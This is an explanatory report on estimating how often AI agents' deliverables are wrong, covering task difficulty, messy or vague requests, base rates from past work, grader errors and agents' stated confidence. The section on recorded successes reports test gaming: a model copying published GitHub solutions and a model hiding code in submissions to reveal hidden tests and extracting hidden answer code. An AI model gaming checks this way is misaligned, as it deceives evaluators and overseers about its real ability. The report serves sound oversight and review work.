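Prompt features influenced the predicted chance of success most on tasks of middling difficulty. At least one was among the five biggest influences for 70.3% of tasks with a near-average predicted chance of success, compared with 26.8% of the easiest tenth of tasks and 6.8% of the hardest tenth. Even 70.3% is below the 97% expected if the five features were picked at random, because half of the 54 features describe the prompt. On the middling tasks, the strongest prompt feature typically had only about 40% as much influence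 as the strongest patch or repository feature.

### What can replace the correct solution?

The main problem for a reviewer is that the patch features come from a known correct solution, which nobody has in advance. The AUROC of 0.863 therefore measures how well difficulty can be predicted with hindsight.

Repository features are available in advance, and their AUROC of 0.839 looks nearly as good. But Al-Haque and Johnson split the data by task, so tasks from the same repository could appear in both the training and test sets. Together AI reports that 37,221 of the dataset's tasks come from 124 repositories, or about 300 each. The 14 repository features may be enough to identify many of these repositories, in which case the predictor could learn each one's success rate without learning how size affects difficulty. The result supports keeping a separate record for each repository more than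 it supports rating an unfamiliar repository by its size.

Before the task starts, a reviewer can replace the patch features with a guess at how far the change will spread. Someone who knows the code can often name the files involved, or search for every place that uses a function. They are much less likely to guess correctly how many lines the correct patch will delete, one of the strongest predictors. Al-Haque and Johnson did not test such guesses, so it is unclear how close they would come to the patch features' AUROC of 0.846.

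After the handover, the reviewer can measure the spread of the agent's change without reading it. The measurement is exact, but it describes what the agent did, which may not be what the task needed. If a correct fix requires edits in ten files and the agent edits six, the incomplete change will look safer than a complete one. An agent that misunderstands a simple bug may instead make a sprawling change. So it makes sense to compare the actual spread with the expected one and raise the risk estimate if they differ a lot in either direction.

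The number of steps may also help estimate risk. In the CoderForge data, failed runs took 18% to 28% more steps on average than successful ones. But that comparison pools different tasks, so some of the gap may only show that hard tasks take more steps.

### Long tool sequences and write actions

Outside coding, the closest equivalent to a patch is the sequence of tool calls that completes a task. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of difficulty in such tasks. Structural difficulty comes from the correct sequence, including its length and whether its calls read or change data. Interaction difficulty comes from the surroundings, such as an ambiguous request, misleading records or an uncooperative user.

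Agents tested on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company had success rates 13 to 20 percentage points lower on tasks with long tool sequences than on those with short ones. In the airline and retail tasks, success rates were 16 to 31 points lower when a large share of the tool calls changed data.

Part of the gap for write actions probably comes from the scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one. Every write can introduce an error into the database, but a mistaken lookup does no harm unless the agent acts on it. The same is true of much real work, so a reviewer can reasonably expect more errors from an agent that issues refunds than from one that only looks up orders.

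Keren and colleagues made the interaction harder by having simulated customers be more ambiguous and less cooperative, and by adding decoy records, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wanted. The correct tool calls stayed the same, but the success rates of two agents fell by 36% to 55%. With a drop of that size, an agent that had succeeded 60% of the time would succeed 27% to 38% of the time. When a different model wrote the harder versions, success fell by only 16% to 37%, so the size of the effect depends on which model designs the obstacles.

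Stronger agents may cope better with both kinds of difficulty. The new airline tasks needed an average of 11 tool calls, up from three in the original benchmark, and included the harder customers and decoys. With one of the two simulated users, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 72% to 64%, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 72% to 34%.

### Extra tools, similar tools and missing tools

Long lists of tools cause much more trouble for weaker models. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested four models on 102 simulated calendar, email and file tasks. The models completed 83% of the tasks with 100 tools visible and 99% when they saw only the next necessary tool at each step, although the second setup also made most of the decisions for them.

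In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of extra tools from those of missing tools. They turned the steps of written solutions to maths problems into tools, then either added unrelated or similar tools or removed the ones the problem needed. The table compares success rates for a weaker and a stronger model in each experiment.

| Change to the tools | Weaker model | Stronger model | Source |
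|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tools visible, up from only the next one needed | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 94% to 48% | Claude Sonnet 4: 100% to 100% | Babu and Iyer |
| Five extra tools from the same area of maths | GPT-4o-mini: 57.9% to 55.3% | GPT-5: 99.2% to 99.2% | Choi and colleagues |
| Needed tools replaced by five others from the same area | GPT-4o-mini: 57.9% to 49.8% | GPT-5: 99.2% to 99.0% | Choi and colleagues |

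GPT-5's results do not show that missing tools are harmless. The model could usually do the maths itself, so it used a tool on only about 4% of the problems even when it had exactly the right ones. But an agent needs a tool for a task such as issuing a refund. On a harder set of 329 problems, Choi and colleagues found that having the right tools made a much larger difference.

Filtering the list of tools can also lower the success rate. When Babu and Iyer showed only the five tools whose descriptions best matched the request, success fell to 61%, from 83% with all 100 visible. Keyword matching can leave out a necessary tool and keep several plausible wrong ones.

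Adding similar tools seems to raise the risk less than adding dependent steps. With only the right tools available, GPT-4o-mini solved 88% of two-step problems and 60% of six-step problems. With 50 closely similar tools added, it solved 88% and 59%. Choi and colleagues conclude that similar tools make long chains even harder, but they lowered this model's success rate by only a few more percentage points.

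Other benchmarks mostly agree that tool count is a weak predictor for capable agents:

- *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) raised the share of unnecessary alternatives among the available tools from none to the maximum. The accuracy of five models stayed flat, even when every alternative had the same name as a needed tool. The needed tools were always available.
- *ComplexMCP* (2026) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse with more than 300 tools to choose from, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely coped.
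- *MCPAgentBench* (2025) found a slight decline for three models as the list grew.

*When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) is an exception. It gave six models questions they could answer without help, then offered one related but unnecessary tool. The share of questions they answered fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. The effect varied a lot between models, and adding one sentence to the instructions recovered up to 45.6 percentage points. A missing answer is also easier for a reviewer to notice than a wrong one.

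When strong agents fail, the cause is increasingly what they do with the results their tools return. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) diagnosed about 6,900 failures by 20 models and attributed 36.7% to tool use. The other 63.3% included misunderstanding the task, stopping before gathering enough evidence and combining the evidence badly. A reviewer therefore learns more about the risk by checking that the agent has every tool it needs and estimating how many results it must combine than by counting the tools.

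### Messy tasks

Benchmarks leave out many of the complications of real work. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 of these, called messiness factors, and gave each of METR's longer tasks one point for every factor that applied. For example, a task scored a point if:

- an early mistake could permanently lower the result
- the environment changed while the agent worked
- the agent had no ready way to check its answer
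- the instructions left real doubt about how METR would score the result

They then compared each task's success rate with the rate predicted from its length. Each additional point on the messiness score was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower relative to that prediction. The score explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

For a task at the agent's 50% horizon, an 8.1-point drop in the success rate multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.39. On GPT-5's curve, making the task about 50% longer would have the same effect.

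This adjustment may be too large for current agents. Kwa and colleagues chose factors that seemed to trouble the models of the time, and they warn that the adjustment may work less well for models released much later. It is also untested on very messy work, since the tasks averaged 3.2 points for messiness and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

People can also misjudge what will make a task harder for an agent. In one test, METR scrambled the file names in a search task and made the request less specific. People took 53 minutes, up from 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original request mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find the file and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more broadly.

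### Requests that leave something out

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured the effect of unclear instructions directly. They wrote a complete version of 48 tasks, then made the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or left them out. Five models, each with four scaffolds, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. The effects depended on what was unclear:

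- **Goal:** agents completed the task 57.2 percentage points less often.
- **Context**, such as which data source to use: agents used an average of 66,600 more tokens, without succeeding more often.
- **Constraints**, such as which files were off limits: agents completed the task only 2.1 points less often, but obeyed the constraints 73.0 points less often.

Leaving information out lowered success more than making it ambiguous in all three cases.

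Unclear constraints are the most worrying for a reviewer because the deliverable can look finished even when the agent has broken one. For example, an agent might set the right permissions on a folder but read a password file it should not have opened. Part of the 73-point drop is built into the experiment, since an agent cannot knowingly follow a rule it hasn't been given. But the same thing happens in real work when someone forgets to write a rule down.

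The drop for unclear goals may overstate the risk when a person is available to answer the agent's questions. Some agents stopped to ask what the user wanted, but they got no reply in the experiment. Huang and colleagues estimate that replies could have helped agents finish some of the incomplete work but would not have prevented most of the constraint violations. Agents that did best with complete instructions did not always do best with incomplete ones, so a ranking from a well-specified benchmark may not apply to vaguer tasks.

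*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found a similar problem in 69 kinds of task that involve operating software systems. When the request did not clearly identify the target, agents often acted on the wrong one. Information about how much damage an action could do had little effect on their behaviour, so a reviewer should not assume that an agent will be more careful when the stakes are higher.

The weak results for prompt wording in Al-Haque and Johnson don't conflict with these large effects, because that study measured grammar, such as pronouns and chains of conjunctions, while Huang and colleagues removed information that the agent needed. As Al-Haque and Johnson point out, a complicated sentence can be clear in context and a simple one ambiguous. A reviewer should focus more on whether the request states the goal, the sources to use and the limits on what the agent may do than on how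 well it is written.

### Which effects remain at a fixed task length?

A reviewer who starts with a failure rate based on task length should adjust it only for difficulty that the length does not already reflect.

METR's messiness effect remains after accounting for task length. Length also doesn't explain the effects of unclear requests and decoy records, because the experiments kept the intended work the same. But a person would also take longer on a vague request, so an estimate of human time may already include some of the effect. To avoid counting it twice, the reviewer can estimate the time for a clearly written version of the task, then raise the risk estimate for whatever the actual request leaves out.

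The evidence that scattered edits, large repositories and long tool sequences raise the risk does not separate their effect from that of task length. Al-Haque and Johnson had no data on how long the tasks take people, and a person also needs longer to change ten files than one. On several fixes in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and agents' success was in line with the contractors' times. The time a newcomer needs therefore probably already includes much of the difficulty these factors add.

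These features are more useful for checking the time estimate. If a change will probably touch ten files, a guess of 15 minutes is likely too low. It is unclear how much of the effect of write actions is separate from task length, because Keren and colleagues did not compare read-heavy and write-heavy tasks of the same length. Extra tools don't call for an adjustment if the agent is strong and has the tools it needs.

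Suppose a one-hour task has six messiness points, about three more than METR's average. GPT-5's curve gives a 34% failure rate for a task of that length, and the three extra messiness points would raise it to about 58%. With a 5% target and no reliance on existing checks, the allowable detection risk would fall from 15% to about 9%. For a newer agent, 58% is better treated as a high estimate until the reviewer has results from similar work.

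## How far do past results on similar tasks predict the next one?

A reviewer who has kept a record of an agent's earlier work can avoid many of these adjustments. If the agent got 15 of its last 100 customer refunds wrong, 15% is a reasonable first estimate for the next refund. It already reflects the usual length of the task, the tools and the way the team writes requests. The 15% is the base rate, and the 100 refunds are the reference class, meaning the past tasks the reviewer treats as similar enough to the new one.

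### Choosing the reference class

Any task belongs to many classes. Suppose a team has to rate a database migration, which is a change to how a program stores its data, in its payment service. An invented log of one agent's work offers several base rates:

| Reference class | Failures | Base rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coding tasks | 60 of 400 | 15% | 12% to 19% |
| Tasks in the payment service | 12 of 60 | 20% | 11% to 32% |
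| Migrations in the payment service | 3 of 8 | 38% | 9% to 76% |

The base rate for all coding tasks is precise, but most of those tasks were nothing like a migration. Eight migrations are too few to give a precise rate for that kind of work. With a 5% target and no reliance on existing checks, the interval from those eight allows a detection risk anywhere from 7% to more than 50%.

A large class can also hide a small group of hard tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 642 coding tasks, 51 of which form a "Hard" split. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 5% of the full set but 41% of the Hard split. Those 51 tasks account for nearly two-thirds of its failures, and it failed only 2% of the others. A reviewer who applied the 5% average to everything would barely check anything, although the hard tasks need a review that misses at most one error in eight.

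Reviewers rarely have a label that separates hard tasks from easy ones so cleanly. They can group past work by repository, type of task or how long the task would take a person, and keep a grouping if its groups fail at clearly different rates.

### What a small record can support

An agent that has completed 20 similar tasks without a failure has an observed failure rate of zero, so the audit formula would require no review. But an agent with a true failure rate f completes 20 independent tasks without a failure with probability (1 − f)^20. That probability is 5% when f is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. At 95% confidence, the clean record therefore rules out only failure rates above about 14%. At a failure rate of 14%, the audit formula would allow a detection risk of about 36%.

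Bayesian updating gives a less extreme estimate than the raw failure rate. The reviewer starts with a prior, an estimate made before looking at the agent's record, and expresses it as imaginary past successes and failures. For example, if similar work suggests a failure rate of 25% and the reviewer gives that estimate the weight of eight tasks, the prior counts as 6 successes and 2 failures. If the agent succeeded on 18 of 20 real tasks, the totals are 24 successes and 4 failures, so the expected failure rate is 4 ÷ 28, or about 14%. If it had succeeded on all 20, the estimate would be 2 ÷ 28, or about 7%.

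The 14% is an estimate, and under this model there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between about 5% and 26%. A reviewer can still use 14% as the chance that the next deliverable is wrong. The range matters more to someone writing a rule for the next thousand deliverables, since an error in the rate would affect all of them.

How much weight the prior deserves depends on how much failure rates vary between kinds of task. If the average rate is p and the standard deviation between kinds is s, the weight is:

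weight = p(1 − p) ÷ s² − 1

If failure rates average 25% across kinds of task, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, the prior gets a weight of about eight tasks. The weight rises to about 37 if the standard deviation is only 7 points and falls to two if it is 25. The prior can come from a wider reference class or from other agents' results on the same work. In the payment example, the service's 20% base rate with a weight of eight tasks adds 1.6 failures to the three observed. The estimate for the next migration is then 4.6 ÷ 16, or 29%, which is more believable than either 15% or 38%.

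This arithmetic assumes that past results are independent, so repeated attempts at the same task count for less than attempts at separate tasks. With k attempts at each task, n attempts count as roughly n ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ) separate tasks, where ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. For GPT-5, that share was about two-thirds in the earlier example. Five attempts at each of four tasks would then count as only five or six separate tasks, and even if all twenty attempts succeeded, they could not rule out a failure rate of 40%.

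### OpenAI's records of its own research

OpenAI has kept this kind of record of the work its researchers delegate to coding agents. The table gives results from OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), as described in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The hours are estimates of human time. Inference and serving code runs finished models and delivers their answers.

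| Type of task | Period | Completed without human help | Not completed unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | March | 23% | 77% |
| 2 to 4 hours | October | 46% | 54% |
| 4 to 8 hours | March | 13% | 87% |
| 4 to 8 hours | October | 35% | 65% |
| Monitoring training runs | 1 August to 18 October | 79% | 21% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 1 August to 18 October | 25% | 75% |

Task type predicted failure much better than task length did. The odds of failure were about 11 times as high for inference and serving code as for monitoring, but only 1.6 times as high in the longer October length band as in the shorter one. In a queue with equal numbers of monitoring and serving tasks, ranking tasks by type alone would separate successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.77. Ranking by length band alone would give 0.56 in a queue split evenly between the two October bands.

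That comparison probably overstates how much task type matters relative to length, because the two length bands are adjacent while the two types are very different. The types may also differ in how long their tasks take a human, which would explain part of the elevenfold difference. Even so, a single base rate for "research work" would clearly be a poor guide to either type.

OpenAI's September post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes how the company judged success. An AI agent classified the outcomes of researchers' sessions. The results covered only tasks for which OpenAI could find a ground-truth outcome and excluded cases where the classifier was uncertain. EconoTimes reports that the November comparison used an updated method, so the details may differ.

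Leaving out tasks with no clear outcome can change a success rate considerably. If one task in five had no clear outcome and agents succeeded on 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The unclear tasks may well be the ones where errors are hardest to see, so it is risky to assume that agents succeed on them as often as on the others.

An agent's record should also show which tasks involved human help. In the September post, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If an agent completes 60% of its tasks but had help on half of those, its estimated failure rate is 40% for supervised work and perhaps 70% for unattended work. The 70% is a high estimate, because some interventions may only have saved time.

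### When the record is out of date

Between March and October, the odds that an agent would fail to finish a task unaided fell by a factor of 2.9 for two-to-four-hour tasks and 3.6 for four-to-eight-hour tasks. At that pace, the odds halve every four or five months. A reviewer who still used the March record in October would have expected 77% of the two-to-four-hour tasks to fail, but 54% did.

When an agent's model changes, the reviewer can include the old record in the prior at a reduced weight. Suppose the old model failed 20 of 100 tasks and the new one has failed 1 of 15. If each old task counts as a tenth of a task, the old record adds 2 failures and 8 successes, and the combined estimate is 3 ÷ 25, or 12%. Pooling all 115 tasks at full weight would give 18%. The weight of a tenth is a judgement, and the reviewer can revise it after seeing how much the last model change altered the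 failure rate.

Stronger models and researchers' better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement in OpenAI's figures, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out. Suppose an agent fails 20% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. If half of its tasks are hard, its overall failure rate is 40%. If people learn to give it fewer hard tasks, and these drop to a quarter of the total, the rate falls to 30% without any change in the agent.

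The mix can also shift towards harder tasks. In May 2026, more than 70% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gave it a task that would take a person over an hour, and OpenAI reports that users had been moving towards longer and harder work. If the agent above improved to failure rates of 15% on easy tasks and 45% on hard ones, but hard tasks grew to 80% of its work, its overall failure rate would be 39%. That is almost no better than before, even though the agent had become a quarter less likely to fail each kind of task.

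Keeping separate records for each type and length of task reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because researchers may still have learned which two-to-four-hour requests the agents handle well. Anthropic's data on success by task length have the same weakness.

### What does a recorded success mean?

A failure rate counts the verdicts of whatever graded the work, and graders make mistakes in both directions. If a grader passes a share a of bad deliverables and fails a share b of good ones, the recorded failure rate is:

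recorded rate = true rate × (1 − a) + (1 − true rate) × b

Suppose the grader passes 40% of bad work and fails 5% of good work. An agent that truly fails 20% of the time will have a recorded failure rate of only 16%, while one that truly fails 2% will have a recorded rate of about 6%, or about three times the true rate.

SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of coding tasks, shows how common grading problems can be. Dan and colleagues reviewed its 731 public tasks and repaired or discarded about two-thirds of them (391 repaired, 89 discarded). Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the work. They tested a rewritten instruction by requiring a second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, to solve the task from the new text alone.

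They sorted the 480 tasks by main defect:

- **403 tasks** had defects that can make correct work fail. In one, agents followed the instructions and reported the name `Sample.app`, but a hidden test expected `Sample`.
- **56 tasks** had defects that can make the task too easy or let incomplete work pass. The tests for one new cache, a store for saved results, checked only how it handled errors, so a cache that never returned anything would have passed.
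- **21 tasks** had miscellaneous problems or changes that fixed no defect.

On 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, often to stop the grader from running tests unrelated to the task. Many correct solutions would have passed without the repairs, so the total does not mean that two-thirds of the old grades were wrong. But after the repairs, Claude Opus 5 failed only about four of the 642 remaining tasks. For an agent that reliable, even a small number of faulty tests would cause most of the recorded failures.

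Agents can also pass without solving the task. One leading model copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. When Dan and colleagues blocked access to GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 make up about 16% of the benchmark. A reviewer who used the original score to rate work on private code would underestimate the failure rate, because private code has no published solution to copy.

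METR (2026) reports a similar problem from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon suite. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

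The resulting time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. A small invented example shows why. If 100 runs include 60 honest successes, 15 successes by cheating and 25 failures, the failure rate is:

- 25% if the cheating runs count as successes
- 29% if the analyst leaves them out
- 40% if they count as failures

When estimating inherent risk, a reviewer should normally count runs in which the agent cheated as failures, because the agent has not shown that it can do the work. METR says that prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in the reviewer's own setting.

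### Passing the tests and being good enough

Even when an agent passes its tests without cheating, its work may fall short of what the person who set the task needs. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR then picked one run per task at random and reviewed 15 of them by hand. None was ready for the project to accept, and the four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of repairs on average.

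Four deliverables is a very small sample. By the same arithmetic as before, the true acceptance rate could be as high as 53% even though none of the four was acceptable.

A larger study the following year found a result close to that upper limit. METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, review 265 test-passing changes written by agents using five models, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know which changes came from an AI, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' test-passing changes. Across all the tasks, the adjusted success rate was about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under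 automated tests.

Not every rejection means the work contained a serious error. The maintainers rejected some changes for verbose code or for breaking the project's style. They also rejected 32% of human work that had already been accepted, which shows how much such judgements vary. The agents could not revise their work after feedback, as human contributors usually do. In the 2025 study, all four test-passing runs lacked adequate tests, but only one lacked correct core functionality.

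The useful failure rate lies between the rate measured by automated tests and the rate measured by maintainers' reviews. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60% of its tasks, maintainers would reject half of the passing work, and half of those rejections concern errors that matter. The failure rate is 40% by the tests, 70% by the maintainers and 55% by the definition of inherent risk used here. With a 5% target, the allowable detection risk is about 9%, compared with 12.5% for a reviewer who relied on the 40% rate.

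Different models can also make different kinds of hidden errors. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automated tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing code did not do its main job. A reviewer who logs only passes would have seen the improvement and missed the increase in these failures. Logging the reason for each rejection takes little extra time and lets the reviewer apply a different standard later.

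### When only reviewed work has a known outcome

Reviewers know the outcome only of work that someone has checked, and they check risky work most closely. Suppose an agent hands over 100 deliverables a week. The reviewer rates 30 as risky, of which 12 are wrong, and 70 as safe, of which 7 are wrong. The true failure rate is 19%. If the reviewer checks only the risky ones, the recorded failure rate will be 40% if they leave unchecked work out of the calculation, or 12% if they count it as successful.

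Checked work has a milder version of the same problem, because a reviewer who misses an error records a success. This can become dangerous if the reviewer uses the record to decide how hard to look next time. Suppose the true failure rate is always 15%, the target is 5%, and the reviewer misses exactly the share of errors that the audit formula allows:

| Round | Estimated inherent risk | Share of errors missed | Failure rate recorded |
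|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 33% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 67% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 100%, since no review is required | 0% |

The reviewer started with the correct estimate, but after three rounds the formula requires no review, and 15% of deliverables go through with a serious error. In practice, the recorded error rate would fall less evenly, and the estimate would fall more slowly if the reviewer kept the older results. To correct for missed errors, the reviewer can divide the recorded rate by the share of errors that reviews catch. In the first round, that gives 10% ÷ 0.67, or the original 15%.

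Errors found later should also change the record of past results. OpenAI released a collection of AI-written mathematical results on 6 October 2026. According to The Rundown AI, the project's revision history shows that three manuscripts were removed by the next day because of a sign error, and that another fourteen were revised. A log completed on the day of release would have listed the three as successes.

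Reviewers can estimate the error rate in work they would otherwise leave unchecked by checking a random sample of it. In the weekly example, the reviewer could draw 14 of the 70 safe-looking deliverables at random, so that each one represents five. If two of the 14 are wrong, the estimate for the safe group is ten errors, and adding the 12 from the risky group gives an overall failure rate of 22%. One week's estimate will be rough, because one more or one fewer error in the sample changes the overall rate by five percentage points. After ten weeks, 14 errors in 140 random checks would give a failure rate of 10% for the safe group, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 16%.

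METR's two studies differed in how they treated runs that failed the tests. In 2025, METR manually reviewed a random sample that included both passing and failing runs. In 2026, maintainers mainly reviewed changes that had passed, and METR assumed that the rest would have failed review too. To test that assumption, it had the maintainers review 31 failing changes covering 27 tasks, and only one task had valid work. This supports the assumption, but a sample of 27 tasks is too small to rule out a true share of tasks with valid work as high as 16%.

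The sample has to be random. If the reviewer picks deliverables that look odd or quick to check, the result will not describe the others. The sampled work also needs as thorough a check as the risky work, since a quick look would miss many errors.

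## Can the agent's own stated confidence be trusted?

A reviewer with no record of similar tasks can still ask the agent how likely its work is to be right. Asking takes almost no effort, and if the answers were accurate, the reviewer could put them straight into the audit formula. The idea goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which tested whether a model can predict which questions it will answer correctly.

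Agents' stated confidence is usually too high, often by 30 percentage points or more. It can still help a reviewer rank deliverables by risk, though it works well in some tests and hardly better than chance in others.

### Before, during and after the work

The most direct test comes from Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They ran agents on 100 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. For each task, a separate agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read files but not run the tests. It gave estimates at different points:

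- **Before the work**, it saw the task and the repository.
- **During the work**, it saw the record of the run after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- **After the work**, it saw the finished code change. In a variant, its instructions were to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Model (actual success rate) | When asked | Average estimate | Calibration error | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
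| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) |
| | After, bug-finding | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | After, bug-finding | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) |
| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) |
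| | After, bug-finding | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

A reviewer who trusted GPT-5.2-Codex's stated confidence of 73% would assume an inherent risk of 27% and allow a detection risk of about 19%. But 65% of the work was wrong, so about 12% of all deliverables would be wrong and still pass review, against a target of 5%.

For all three models, the average success rate was a better predictor than the agent's own estimates. Giving every GPT-5.2-Codex task the same 35% chance of success yields a Brier score of 0.23, compared with 0.31 to 0.40 for the agent's estimates in the table (lower is better). The average rate was known only afterwards in the experiment, but a reviewer can approximate it from their log.

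Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from flaws in the benchmark. Dan and colleagues later found that more than half of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks had defects that could make correct work fail. If the tests wrongly failed a quarter of GPT-5.2-Codex's correct solutions, its true success rate was 47%, and the gap between its confidence after the work and its success rate shrinks from 38 points to 26. But if those grading errors were random, they would have lowered the AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.58, so they wouldn't explain the poor ranking.

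Seeing the finished code did not improve the ranking. For all three models, the AUROC was slightly higher before the work than after it, but the intervals are too wide to show a real difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution draws attention away from what makes the task hard. Before adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, one agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it would need to know the exact name of an internal option. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy solution, but the solution failed.

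Confidence fell during the work in both successful and failed runs. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. The drop was slightly larger in successful runs (46 points) than in failed runs (38 points), so a reviewer who treated a big drop as a warning would have been slightly more likely to flag a successful run than a failed one. GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error improved from 0.32 to 0.19 as its confidence fell, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks successful runs above failed ones, was 0.53 at both points. Only Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC improved, from 0.49 to 0.64.

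*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found similar optimism in other models. Before attempting 1,140 short Python tasks, every model overestimated its success rate, although most ranked the tasks better than chance. On 499 longer coding tasks, the models gave an estimate after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues may have found a different result because they asked a separate agent to look for signs of trouble, whereas these agents were judging their own work in progress. Only four of the ten models ranked the longer tasks clearly better with their final estimates than with their estimates after the first step.

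### What a bug-finding prompt changes

Telling the agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates, which was bound to improve calibration when they were all too high. To see whether it did more than that, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for successful and failed work:

- **GPT-5.2-Codex:** 11 points for successes and 12 for failures
- **Gemini 3 Pro:** 5 points for successes and 18 for failures
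- **Claude Opus 4.5:** 8 points for successes and 16 for failures

The bug-finding prompt only made GPT-5.2-Codex more pessimistic about everything. It seems to have helped the other two models find some real faults, though neither difference was statistically significant. In one case, a one-line change to a library catalogue failed, though the agent had given it an 85% chance of success under the ordinary prompt. Under the bug-finding prompt, the agent noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and lowered its estimate to 25%.

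The bug-finding prompt cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary one. That is cheap for a coding task. However, a separate agent that reads the finished code is a control, even if it runs on the same model, so a reviewer who uses its verdict to lower the estimate of inherent risk should not also count it as a check.

Agreement between models isn't strong evidence that a prediction is correct either, since the models may all be overconfident in the same way. Before the work, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

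### Why correcting the numbers is not enough

If an agent is always too optimistic, the obvious remedy is to correct its estimates using past results. A common method is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to a log of stated confidence and actual outcomes:

corrected chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × stated confidence + b))

Changing *b* moves all the estimates up or down, and *a* sets how far apart they are. For example, with a = 1.5 and b = −1.7, a stated 50% becomes 28%, 73% becomes 35% and 90% becomes 41%.

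Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex gave after doing the work, and cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the correction keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. In the example above, the deliverables that the agent rated at 90% and 50% would have inherent risks of 59% and 72% after the correction. These allow detection risks of about 8% and 7%, so the reviewer would check both almost equally thoroughly.

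Those values of *a* and *b* are invented, but with an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected chances of success couldn't be spread much more widely. If the estimates follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, about four-fifths of the corrected chances would lie between 27% and 43%. Suppose 65 of 100 deliverables are wrong and the reviewer can check 50. A random 50 would include about 33 of the wrong ones, and the 50 with the lowest confidence would include about 35. With an AUROC of 0.85, the 50 with the lowest confidence would include about 44.

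*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that, after calibration, the probabilities a small coding model assigned to its own words had a calibration error of only 0.002 on Python tasks, but an AUROC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. A method that used the model's internal representations had a worse calibration error of 0.040 but a much better AUROC of 0.78. That method is far more useful for deciding what to check, but a reviewer who uses a closed model through its normal interface can't access its internal representations.

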